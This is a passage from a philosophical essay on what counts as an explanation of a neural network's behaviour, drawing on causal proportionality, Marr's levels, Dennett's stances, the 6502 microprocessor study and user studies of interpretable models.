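Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, replies that Sober considers only single events, whereas Putnam's argument is strongest for kinds of events. If one smoker's cigarettes contained a certain carcinogen, that chemical may explain this smoker's cancer very well. But if other brands contain other carcinogens, the chemical explains only some of the cancers among smokers, and removing it would prevent only some of them, whereas smoking explains them all. Ross considers this difference objective, because it concerns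 how many cases a cause controls. She accepts that the more specific cause is sometimes the better one to cite. If every brand contained the same carcinogen and no others, removing it would make smoking safe, and it would be better to cite the chemical than smoking.

Ross's reply seems to apply to mechanisms of refusal as much as to cigarettes. A model may refuse one request through certain activations and refuse a request in another language through different ones. Anyone who wants to know why the model refuses such requests has to find what the cases have in common or establish that they have nothing in common.

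Thomas Bontly offers a milder version of the view that detail is a matter of taste. He suggests that people dislike excess detail because it breaks a rule of conversation, which is to say as much as the purpose requires and no more. Someone who mentions that the bolt snapped *suddenly* implies that the suddenness mattered. But Cei Maslen points out that the vaguer statement may contain information that the detailed one lacks, such as that a gradual snap would have been enough too. Likewise, "the larger input was 5" covers runs that never took place, and no further detail about the run on (3, 5) would add that information.

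Sober raises a different difficulty for the view that an effect's causes are the things it depends on. Holmes and Watson both shoot Moriarty through the heart at the same moment. His death depends on neither shot alone, because the other would have killed him anyway. If causes have to be necessary for their effects, neither man caused the death, and the cause was that one or the other shot him. A network could contain the same redundancy if two units are active and either is enough to trigger a refusal. An experimenter who switches off one unit at a time will see no change and may conclude that neither matters. Switching off both stops the refusal, which shows that it depended on at least one of them being active. So we can still require an explanation to show what a behavior depends on, as long as we allow that the behavior may depend on a combination of values and not on any single one.

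### Choosing the variables

Laura Franklin-Hall argued in 2016 that Woodward's account favors the coarser explanation of Sophie's pecking only if someone has already chosen suitable variables. Suppose the target is described as either scarlet or not scarlet. "Had it not been scarlet, Sophie would not have pecked" is false, since it might have been crimson and she would have pecked at that too, so "red or not red" does better. Now suppose the variable's only values are scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan, so every intervention on this variable has the predicted effect, and on Woodward's account "scarlet" is as good an answer as "red".

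Requiring a variable's values to cover every possible target would allow both "red or not red" and a variable with a separate value for each shade. The more detailed variable lets us answer every what-if question that "red or not red" does, and others. If answering more what-if questions makes an explanation better, the most detailed variables give the best explanations.

Woodward came to accept part of this, and in his later work proportionality permits coarse variables without requiring them. He adds that explanations in terms of exact physical states are never available in practice, because nobody knows the exact state of a pigeon or the exact laws of physics. This reply is fair for pigeons but fails for neural networks, because anyone who has a runnable copy of a model has access to every activation and every rule. The most detailed explanation is therefore available, and Woodward's standard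 alone gives no reason to look for a coarser one.

A preference for coarse explanations therefore needs a further standard to support it. Franklin-Hall proposes one, which she calls causal economy. According to *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, her account balances abstraction (roughly, the number of possible situations in which the cause is present) against stability (roughly, how much more robust the cause makes the effect). Red beats scarlet because it covers more situations and makes the pecking just as robust. This is a principled reason to prefer "red", but someone still has to decide how to weigh abstraction against stability when they conflict. For example, "it picks the larger number" covers all inputs but is wrong about some of them, while "it picks the larger of two numbers whose sum is at least zero" covers fewer inputs but is always right.

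### When more detail improves an explanation

Carl Craver and David Kaplan defend explanations that describe the parts of a mechanism and how they work together, as when neuroscientists explain how a nerve cell fires. In *Are More Details Better?*, they argue that more *relevant* detail makes such explanations better. They reject the view that more detail is always better, which critics had attributed to defenders of these explanations. On their account, relevance depends on the contrast being explained, so a complete explanation of why one thing happened rather than another contains all the factors that bear on that contrast, and only those.

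The trace fails the "only" part of this standard, and the slogan about the larger number can fail the "all" part. If someone asks why the network gave 1 rather than −3 on the input (−3, −5), the answer has to mention the ReLU around the sum, which turns −8 into zero. This detail makes the explanation longer and better, and someone who always preferred the shorter explanation would leave it out.

Craver and Kaplan's position conflicts with Putnam's much less than it seems to, since he too objected to irrelevant detail. But on their view, if most of the values in a large model were relevant to some behavior, the complete explanation of that behavior would be nearly as long as the trace, and leaving out relevant values would make it worse.

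### What a runnable model changes

A single trace does not mark which of its values mattered. But someone who can run experiments on the model could, given enough time and computing power, label every number in the trace by its effect on the output.

Geiger and colleagues partly agree with this person. If people wanted to explain only one sharply defined behavior of one system at one time, they could hardly ask for more than a causal account that lets them control it. But the researchers think people are almost never in that situation. People see a small sample of what a system does and want to know about the rest, and to predict what it will do after further training. The tasks that interest them, such as summarizing a text, are also open-ended and often vague.

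Running the model shows how it behaves on one new input at a time, but not across a class of inputs too large to test individually. Experiments on the current weights also don't establish how the model will behave after further training changes them.

Anyone who can run a model can compute any counterfactual about its variables, such as "what if this activation had been zero?" But people often ask vaguer questions, such as "would it have answered if the request had been harmless?", and no variable in the code is called "harmless". There may be thousands of harmless versions of the request, some of which the model answers and some of which it refuses. Running the model gives the result for each one, but a person has to decide which versions the question is about.

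### The version that survives

How many traces would have produced the same behavior depends on how finely we describe the behavior. If we mean the exact score that a language model gave to every token in its vocabulary, there may be very few. If we mean that it refused, there are an enormous number. The argument therefore works best for questions about kinds of behavior, and we can restate it for them:

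1. A question about a kind of behavior concerns many possible runs, which may differ in nearly all their values.
2. An explanation has to state what those runs share and other runs lack, or show that they fall into several groups with different causes.
3. One trace cannot show this. A runnable model lets people test a proposed answer, but they have to come up with the answer, and they may need terms that appear nowhere in the code.

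Sober can accept most of this version because it allows that a trace describes real causes. Franklin-Hall showed that a preference for coarse variables cannot be derived from interventions alone. This version derives the preference from the question instead, because a person who asks why a model refuses harmful requests has already grouped many different runs together.

Some questions group very few cases together, so answering them requires detail. In the Feynman test, for example, a rough description of the activations would have left out the rounding differences that made the texts diverge.

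## Levels of description and their dependence on the reader

The neuroscientist David Marr thought that understanding a machine that processes information requires asking three kinds of question about it. He came to this view after being disappointed by recordings of nerve cells.

Horace Barlow, who recorded single neurons, wrote in 1972 that an account of what each nerve cell does, and of how it responds to other cells, is "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system". He reasoned that nothing else controls what the cells do. Someone could make the same argument for a complete trace, because it records every cause of a network's output.

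Marr shared the excitement at first. In *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, he recalls his own theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. In this theory, each of the cerebellum's 15 million Purkinje cells could learn more than 200 patterns. But even if this was correct, he still did not know how to program a mechanical arm. He also considers the "grandmother cell", an imaginary neuron that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view. Someone who found one would know that it exists, but not why the brain has it or how to build it from other cells. In a passage quoted in Information Philosopher's *David Marr*, Marr agrees with Barlow that nothing else is looking at what the cells do, but objects that Barlow leaves out what their activity is for.

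### Marr's three levels

Marr explains his levels with a supermarket cash register. The computational level concerns what the device does and why. The register adds prices, and the reason it adds rather than multiplies is that shoppers expect certain things of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order of the goods should not matter. Paying for them in two piles should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. According to Marr, these rules define addition. (They need a little help. A register that took the cube root of the sum of the cubes would obey them all, and would charge about $4.50 for two items priced at $3 and $4. To exclude it, we can add that any number of one-cent sweets costs that number of cents.)

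The algorithmic level describes how the device represents numbers and what steps it takes. A register might use ordinary decimal digits, add from the right and carry when a column exceeds 9. The implementation level describes the physical form, such as toothed wheels or electronic circuits. A child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the register. Marr also mentions a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden building set, that plays tic-tac-toe using a standard method that cannot lose.

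The three levels constrain each other only loosely, so some facts need an explanation at one level and not at another. The spot people see after staring at a light bulb is explained mainly by the physical workings of the eye. But when a line drawing of a cube seems to flip back and forth, few people would accept an explanation that described the neurons without mentioning that the drawing fits two different cubes.

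For the small network from the earlier sections, the "what" is that it outputs the larger of two positive numbers. It does so by adding their difference to their sum and halving the result. It could have used a different algorithm, such as x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1), which adds to the first number any amount by which the second exceeds it. The "why" depends on what somebody uses the network for. In a shop where the cheaper of two items is free, it would compute the right price for a pair. *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* (2022) argues that this "why" has its own explanatory role, which is to show that the function suits the task. Nobody could learn of the shop's offer from a trace, the weights, or any experiment on the network.

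Marr also points out that any way of representing information makes some of it explicit and pushes the rest into the background. In decimal digits, it is easy to see that 1,000 is a power of 10 and harder to see that 1,024 is a power of 2. In binary it is the other way round. A trace makes the value of every unit explicit, but readers have to work out what those values have in common across runs.

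### Where weights and activations belong

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the three levels to systems like ChatGPT. At the computational level, they start from the fact that developers train a language model mainly to predict the next token. They describe earlier work that inferred from this alone that a language model should do better when the right answer is common text, even on tasks where how common it is should not matter.

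The prediction held for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. It counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. It decoded a simple cipher correctly for 51% of messages that were probable sentences and 13% of those that were improbable strings of words. These differences in probability explain the strange pattern of errors without reference to activations, but they don't explain how GPT-4 counted or what went wrong inside it on a particular list.

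That is a question for the algorithmic level, and Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call the trace a trivial answer to it. Until somebody has interpreted a trained network, they argue, one can only point to its activation vectors as the representations and to its forward pass as the algorithm. They also warn against describing the training process instead. In one earlier application of Marr's levels to a game-playing network, the "algorithm" was its training procedure, which does not describe what the trained network does when it plays.

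Researchers disagree about whether weights and activations belong to the algorithm. Ku and colleagues put them at the implementation level, alongside the neurons of a brain, though they concede that neural networks "blur the line" between that level and the algorithmic one. In the 1980s, the psychologist Donald Broadbent similarly held that network models of memory concern only the physical level, so psychological evidence has no bearing on them. Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, answered that their model described how a system represents, stores and retrieves information, which is what Marr meant by the algorithmic level.

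If they are right, a language model's weights and activations belong to its algorithm, and the chip is the implementation. The Feynman test gives this view some support. Differences in rounding changed the text while the weights stayed the same, so there is at least one level below the weights. But the term "implementation" is loose enough to fit either side's view. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) uses it for software as well as hardware. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, criticizes the term for combining three different things. Marr himself once had four levels. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), he put a level between algorithm and hardware for the mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed, and weights would fit well there.

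McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, offers what seems the best solution. He treats the three levels as three kinds of question we can ask about a system at any scale. An accounting program may run in the language Lisp, which runs on machine code, which runs on circuits. Each layer implements the one above it and is implemented by the one below. Similarly, the three middle units implement "add the difference to the sum", and a chip implements the three units. The number of layers in a system is an empirical matter, and a trace describes only one of them.

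A trained network may have no exact description at a level above its units. Rumelhart and McClelland compare two ways of producing a program in assembly code, a language close to the hardware. If someone writes the program in Pascal, a higher-level language, and translates it automatically, the Pascal version describes the result exactly, but a program written directly in assembly code may match no Pascal program. They think the familiar concepts of psychology are like Newton's mechanics, which is simple and nearly right over a wide range but fails where quantum theory is needed. The Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote is closer to the translated program, because Astra started from a plan, whereas nobody starts from such a plan when training a network in the ordinary way.

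An approximate description can still be a good one. McClamrock notes that an adding machine that goes wrong only on enormous numbers is still an adder, while one that goes wrong on everything above 7 probably is not. The small network fails to give the larger number whenever its inputs have a negative sum, which is true of half of all possible pairs. Whether "it picks the larger number" is an acceptable description therefore depends on the inputs the network normally receives. If they are prices, it never fails, because their sum is never negative.

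### Size, abstraction and explanation

People who ask for a "higher-level" account of a model may want different things. Craver, Tabery and Illari (2024), in *Notes to Mechanisms in Science*, warn of a "considerable danger of equivocation" between senses of the word "level". *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* separates levels of abstraction from levels of organization and levels of explanation.

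The simplest levels are levels of size. *Parts and wholes* describes things as being on the same level if they are about equally big, wherever in nature they occur. In a network, units, layers and the whole model are three such levels.

A more abstract description records fewer differences. Geiger and colleagues give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general method for training networks. Adam is a version of it that specifies how to update the weights, and a particular use of Adam also specifies how large the updates are. Each description adds detail without moving to smaller parts. Similarly, we can say that Y2 is 2 or only that it is above zero.

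Levels of explanation, such as Marr's, differ in the question they are meant to answer. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, describe Marr's levels as three perspectives on a mechanism, of which the computational one relates the mechanism to the environment in which it has to work.

A description can cover a larger part of a model without being more abstract. A list of every activation in a layer covers more than a single neuron, but it is just as detailed and does no more to explain what the layer is for. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), some researchers study single neurons, others study circuits (groups of components that compute something together), and others study the geometry of activity across many units. A researcher who moves from neurons to circuits is studying something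 larger, but if the result is only a wiring diagram, it may still not explain the algorithm.

The function of a part can also change while its size and inner workings stay the same. McClamrock's example is an air valve in a carburetor, which is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Someone could know everything about the valve itself without knowing which it is. In the small network, a 2 in Y2 means the second input is 2 larger than the first, but only because of where Y2 gets its numbers.

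### Dennett's three stances

Marr's levels sort explanations. The philosopher Daniel Dennett starts from prediction instead, and in *True Believers* (1981) he describes three strategies for it.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its materials and the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. The prediction fails if the clock breaks or is pumped full of liquid helium, and then one has to go back to the physics.

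Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe given its situation, then what it ought to want, and then what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. A person playing against a chess computer may know nothing about its program and still expect it not to take a knight, because it would lose a rook by doing so. The stance rarely yields exact predictions. It can't be used to predict exactly which shares a trader will buy, but it may justify confidence that the trader will not buy utilities today.

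A trace is the most detailed description of a model from the design stance. It leaves out the physics of the chip, and its reader assumes that the chip multiplies correctly. People who ask why a chatbot refused a request usually want an answer from the intentional stance, for example that the chatbot believed the request was harmful and aims to avoid harm.

Dennett recognizes that beliefs and desires can be attributed too easily. One could say that a lectern stays where it is because it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to remain there. He doesn't count the lectern as a believer because this description predicts nothing that people didn't already know. He also distinguishes the claim that a system's behavior follows a pattern we can describe with beliefs and desires from the claim that a similar pattern inside the system produces the behavior. So even if treating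 a chatbot as wanting to please its users predicts its replies very well, we can't conclude that some group of activations corresponds to that desire.

### Whether only the reader is at fault

All these levels may seem to exist for people's convenience. Marr says that some information is hard to recover from a representation, but how hard depends on who is looking. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute, as translating their computations into "human-understandable algorithms". Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, write that a complete mathematical description of a language model would be useless on its own as a genuine explanation of what the model does in a specific context. A skeptic can answer that it would be useless only to humans, because a mind with enough memory and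 speed could calculate any of the model's outputs and would not need the description "it picks the larger number".

Dennett takes this objection seriously and presents a version he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose that Martians far more intelligent than us arrive on Earth and understand people as completely as engineers understand a thermostat. They can predict the closing Dow Jones average days ahead by calculating the path of every particle on Wall Street, without supposing that anyone believes or wants anything. If people have beliefs only from the point of view of observers too slow to do the physics, then it seems that having beliefs is not an objective fact about people.

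Dennett replies with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. The Martians predict every movement of his fingers and vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have dialed and spoken in indefinitely many other ways, or someone else could have placed the order, and the market would have behaved the same way afterward. If the Martians do not see this, they have missed a real pattern in the world. Dennett compares them to someone who has studied one spark plug and does not realize that other devices would work in the same socket.

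A defender of the Martians can say that they miss nothing. They can calculate what would have followed from any other movement of the broker's fingers, and they would find that the market took the same course. They can work out every other such substitution the same way. They lack only the phrase "ordering 500 shares", which spares slower minds the calculation.

Dennett imagines a contest in which a Martian and a human watch a Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone and predict what will happen next. She asks whether the caller is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate a vast number of other things, including that the car will slow down at an intersection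 five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human knew nothing about the intersection. To a Martian who had never thought of people as having plans, the human's success would look like magic.

A listener in Oxford pointed out that the Martian could include the human in its calculations, and then the human's prediction would not surprise it. Dennett agrees that the Martian would foresee the prediction word by word, as if it were appearing on a Ouija board. But the Martian would still be baffled by how something so cut off from the car and the intersection could produce a true sentence about them.

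Dennett's answer refutes only part of the objection. How well one can predict the evening from Mrs. Gardner's words is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on how clever the observer is. His later paper "Real Patterns" connects the reality of a pattern with the possibility of a shorter description. But nothing in the story prevents a Martian from finding the pattern. A Martian that calculated all the alternatives and sorted them by their effect on the market would have found it. One that never sorted them could predict the result of each telephone call but couldn't say what kinds of call move the market. Human limits therefore explain why people need short descriptions, but not why some of those descriptions work.

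Dennett accepts that two interpretations of the same person may predict equally well, and that one real pattern does not rule out another. When two interpretations do predict equally well, he thinks there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes. Readers with different questions, like the people van Fraassen describes, could likewise look for different patterns in the same trace, and all of those patterns could be real.

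### When the reader is another AI system

An AI system can read numbers far faster than a person, so in this respect it is closer to the Martians. If Thompson is right that the quality of an explanation does not depend on its readers' skills, an account of a language model might be a good explanation even if only another AI system could use it.

The Breakout experiments suggest that speed is not enough, because human slowness can't explain Astra's failure to recover how the new games worked. Even where the reading succeeded, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced a program that replaced the network's many multiplications with steps a programmer could follow.

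People then have to judge the AI reader's explanations. A program is fairly easy to test, because someone can run it beside the network and compare the moves each makes, as the researchers did. A sentence such as "it refused because the request mentioned a weapon" is harder to test, because someone has to decide which other requests to try and which internal values to change. The same difficulty arises with tools that turn activations into text. Without such tests, people would be like Dennett's Martian, who sees true sentences appear and cannot tell how the speaker arrived at them.

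Comparing outputs can also fail to expose a false report. Suppose an AI reader reports that the small network computes its output as x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1). The formula gives the same result as the network for any two prices, so no test on prices would expose the mistake, but an intervention would. On the input (5, 3), the formula adds nothing to the first price, so if the report were true, no middle unit would carry the amount by which the first price exceeds the second. But Y1 does carry that amount, and holding it at 0 lowers the output from 5 to 4.

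## Experiments in which people had the complete record

Researchers can test how much a complete record explains by recording a machine that engineers already understand. They analyze the record as if they knew nothing about the machine, then compare their results with what the engineers know. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) did this with the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and Commodore 64 home computers.

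Their real subject was neuroscience. Many neuroscientists believed that they mainly lacked data, and that large enough recordings and good algorithms would reveal how a brain processes information. This belief is hard to test on a brain because nobody knows the right answer.

### The chip, and what a student knows about it

The 6502 contains 3,510 transistors, which are electrical switches. A team called Visual6502 had photographed the silicon of several chips through a microscope and worked out how the transistors connect. The simulator they built from this wiring diagram generates about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, covering the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used it to simulate ten seconds each of the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could also force any transistor into a chosen state, so they could run experiments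 as well as read the trace.

Students of computer architecture learn how such a chip works without seeing a recording. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, such as one to add the numbers in two registers (small stores that hold one number each). A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the right circuits. The arithmetic unit adds the numbers, and the next instruction may send the result back to memory. Students can also explain that the arithmetic unit adds using a chain of small adders, each of which adds two binary digits and passes on a carry. Each small adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

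This account covers every program the chip could run and hardly mentions individual transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead toward that account.

### What the methods found

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" begins with the chip's wiring diagram. An algorithm sorted the transistors in one region of the chip into types according to their connections. One type held a state between clock ticks, and another controlled how three registers exchanged data with the rest of the chip. These groups are real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting revealed nothing about instructions or arithmetic. A simulator given the same diagram reproduces everything the chip does. Someone can therefore predict the chip's behavior perfectly without knowing anything a computer architecture student learns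 about how it works.

Next the researchers imitated lesion studies, in which neuroscientists damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on, and counted a game as lost if the chip failed to draw its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference to any game, and for 1,560 it stopped all three. Another 186 each stopped just one game. The 6502 came out in 1975, six years before Donkey Kong, so none of its transistors could have been designed for that game. They carry out simple steps such as adding binary digits. If only one of the three games uses a certain operation while starting up, a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that the transistors behind that operation are specific to that game.

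Neuroscientists also describe neurons by what they respond to most strongly. Jonas and Kording compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, and found a few transistors that were strongly "tuned" to particular levels of brightness. None of the five examples they show is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in artificial neural networks, where a unit's activity can fail to reflect how much it contributes to the outcome because of what later units do with its signal.

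Other results closely resembled brain data. As with neurons, pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, yet treating them as independent gave very poor predictions of how many would switch on together. When the researchers averaged the activity in each region of the chip, they saw rhythms like those neuroscientists study for clues to how brain regions communicate. In the chip, these rhythms are a byproduct of the computation and reveal little about where information goes.

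The researchers then used the regional averages to test for influences between regions with a method called Granger causality. One signal "Granger-causes" another if its past helps to predict the other's future better than the other's past alone would. This can mislead, because a signal can help to predict something without causing it, as a falling barometer does with rain. The results correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator (a register that holds the results of arithmetic) and that the decoder affects the bits that record the chip's status. But they wrongly indicated that two independent parts of the decoder communicated during Donkey Kong, and they did not show the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall.

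Only the last method used all 3,510 transistors at once. It approximates their activity as a mixture of a few underlying signals, and Jonas and Kording chose six because that number gave the most interpretable results. They compared the six with 25 signals whose purpose engineers know. Some of the six closely followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The method found these real parts of the chip's operation without any prior information about them. But someone who learned only that the chip has a clock and reads and writes memory would not know that it executes instructions, or how it adds.

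That is roughly why Jonas and Kording judged that the results fell well short of understanding. For them, a satisfying answer was a hierarchy in which circuits do identifiable jobs for larger circuits, and no method produced any part of it. They concluded that neuroscientists would not understand a processor by these methods, but not that they never could.

### Whether the test was fair

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some in the audience said they had thought of the same experiment years before, and others said he was attacking a straw man. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between a chip and a brain "provocative, but misleading". A brain varies in its response to the same situation, has spare circuits that take over when others fail, and rewires itself as it learns.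 A chip does none of this. Its software is also separate from its hardware, whereas Sejnowski holds that in the brain the software is the hardware.

Jonas and Kording accept most of these differences but think that many of them should make the chip easier to analyze, since it is small and deterministic, has one kind of part, and can be manipulated however experimenters like. Sejnowski's objection concerns what the study implies about brains, so it does not affect the finding that these methods did not explain the chip even when applied to a complete record of it. Artificial neural networks resemble the chip in that people can record and change everything inside them, but like the brain, they acquire their structure by learning.

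A more damaging objection is that the researchers used the methods naively, and they describe the study as a check on naive use. They simulated only the start-up of three games, with nobody playing, and the removal experiment had only two possible results for each game. In an online Q&A, *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), Jonas said that one critic thought the paper merely showed him to be a bad experimentalist. He also said that many neuroscientists agreed with his criticism of every method except the one they used themselves.

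The critic has a point, because researchers do not stop after one pass. Someone who found 186 puzzling transistors would design a new experiment to find out what they had in common. Benster sketches such a series of experiments in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* An experimenter would set the voltages on one transistor and learn that it is a switch, then do the same with a handful of transistors and discover logic gates, and then work up to an adder. Combined with the wiring diagram, the results might give engineers the description they want. This seems plausible for a chip, but the experimenter has to decide which transistors belong together before testing them as a group. Benster notes that nobody knows whether a brain divides into such modules, and the same question arises for a trained network.

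*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) attributes the chip study's failure to the lack of a prior theory about which structures do what. This agrees with what Jonas and Kording say. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. They would also have liked to control exactly which code the chip was running, so that each experiment tested a single operation. *The Giant Hippocampus* also criticizes AI interpretability for repeating the mistake by producing maps of correlations. That criticism is too broad, since interpretability researchers also change internal values and observe the effects.

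A later study shows that what can be learned from a complete record depends on the method used. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) perturbed the 6502's transistors one at a time at 320 points in the run and checked which others changed within half a clock tick. In one stretch of the recording, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs of transistors were linked in this way. The researchers then trained a neural network to recognize linked pairs from ordinary recordings, using transistors from one half of the list, and tested it on transistors from the other half. The network did significantly better than Granger causality.

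The recordings therefore contained evidence about causes that the earlier analysis had missed. But the network learned to find that evidence only because experiments had already supplied thousands of correct answers. Even a perfect list of links would be another wiring diagram, showing that one transistor affects another but not that the two are part of an adder.

### Knowing that a part matters and knowing what it does

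*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* distinguishes causal relevance from causal role, and the removal experiment illustrates the difference. If forcing a transistor on stops Donkey Kong from working, that shows the transistor is causally relevant, but the result is compatible with many different accounts of its role.

It is sometimes hard to establish even whether a part of a system is relevant to a behavior. If researchers suddenly silence a certain region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing is disrupted at once. If they destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. Sudden silencing also upsets the circuits that receive the region's signals, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the region itself contributes. When researchers switch off one component of a language model, they may instead underestimate its importance, because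 later components may partly make up for the loss.

Interventions are more informative when they can distinguish between rival explanations. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex become active. Each side might sustain this activity alone, both might hold copies of it, or each might need the other. Researchers briefly silenced one side and found that its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover in time for the movement. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Testing only one side at a time would have been misleading, as with Holmes's and Watson's shots.

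For the same reason, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared damaging single elements with damaging several at once in a small network that plays an arcade game. The number of possible combinations makes this approach difficult. The 6502 has 3,510 transistors but more than six million pairs of them, so an experimenter needs some idea of what to look for.

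### People shown a model they could work out by hand

Jonas and Kording already knew how the chip works, so their study did not test whether a newcomer with the same data would understand it. Other researchers have given ordinary people complete access to much smaller models. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out what a simple model would output for a given input, and what it would output if the input changed slightly. People made more mistakes as the number of operations rose. This fits the view that a trace fails to explain only because it is too long.

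In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found a problem that the length of the record cannot easily explain. They recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments on estimating New York apartment prices with help from a model. The model was a simple formula that multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. One version used two features, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and another used eight. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all of them, so differences between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

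In the first experiment, participants practiced on ten apartments and then assessed twelve more. For each one they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the real price. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, so in that sense they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments, their price estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, even though staying closer would have made them more accurate.

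The last apartment was chosen so that the model would misprice it. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's price was far too high because the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see that number had the information they needed to notice the problem, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not see inside the model.

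| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did people who saw the formula correct the error less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated each price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | Nobody had to guess the model's prediction | Yes |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | As above, with a note that the apartment was unusual | No significant difference |

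The first results had two likely explanations. The formula's numbers might have distracted people from the odd apartment, or people who could predict the model well might have written down a high guess and then stuck to it. The fourth experiment removed the guessing step. The effect remained when people got no warning about the unusual rooms, so sticking to a guess cannot be the whole explanation. It disappeared when a message drew attention to those rooms, which fits the idea that the formula's numbers had distracted people.

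The participants were members of the public working with one formula on one task, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that experts or other models might give different results. The effect was also less consistent on a milder test case, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Still, the formula was short enough to remember and to check by hand, so the length of the record does not explain why people overlooked the error.

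The researchers designed the trap by looking at the numbers in the same formula and seeing that bathrooms would push the price too high. They were asking where the model would go wrong, whereas the participants were asking what an apartment was worth. This difference fits van Fraassen's view that information becomes an explanation only in answer to a question.

### Asking a recorded program why

If the question matters, a tool that starts from questions should make a record more useful. *Designing the Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2004) presented such a tool for Alice, a system in which beginners build animated 3D worlds. Ko and Myers had found that half of the errors programmers made in Alice came from false assumptions formed while trying to fix earlier errors. The Whyline lets programmers ask why something did or did not happen instead of guessing which code to inspect.

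One participant was building a Pac-Man game and expected Pac to shrink when the ghost touched him. When he stayed the same size, she picked "why didn't Pac resize" from a menu. The Whyline showed the condition that had blocked the change: Pac had already eaten the big dot, so the ghost was no longer chasing him. She had been about to look for an error in a program that was working correctly.

Ko and Myers compared five people who built a game using the Whyline with four from an earlier study who had built the same game without it. On six problems that came up in both studies, people with the Whyline found the cause almost eight times faster on average. In 90 minutes, they completed an average of 3.2 of the game's six requirements, compared with 2.25 for people without it. The groups were tiny, the researchers had not assigned people at random, and they kept improving the tool between sessions.

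Ko and Myers tested a later version more carefully in *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (2009). This version works on recordings of programs in Java, a widely used professional language. A user runs the program until something goes wrong, moves a slider to that moment in the recording, and clicks on what looks wrong. The tool then works backward to find the instruction that produced the output, the source of that instruction's values, and the condition or earlier instruction that caused it to run. In a drawing program that painted strokes in the wrong color, this led to the line of code that mixed the colors, where the programmer had used the green slider's value for the blue component.

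The recording alone is not enough to answer a "why didn't" question, because the relevant code never ran. The tool has to search the program for code that could have produced the missing result and then find out what kept it from running.

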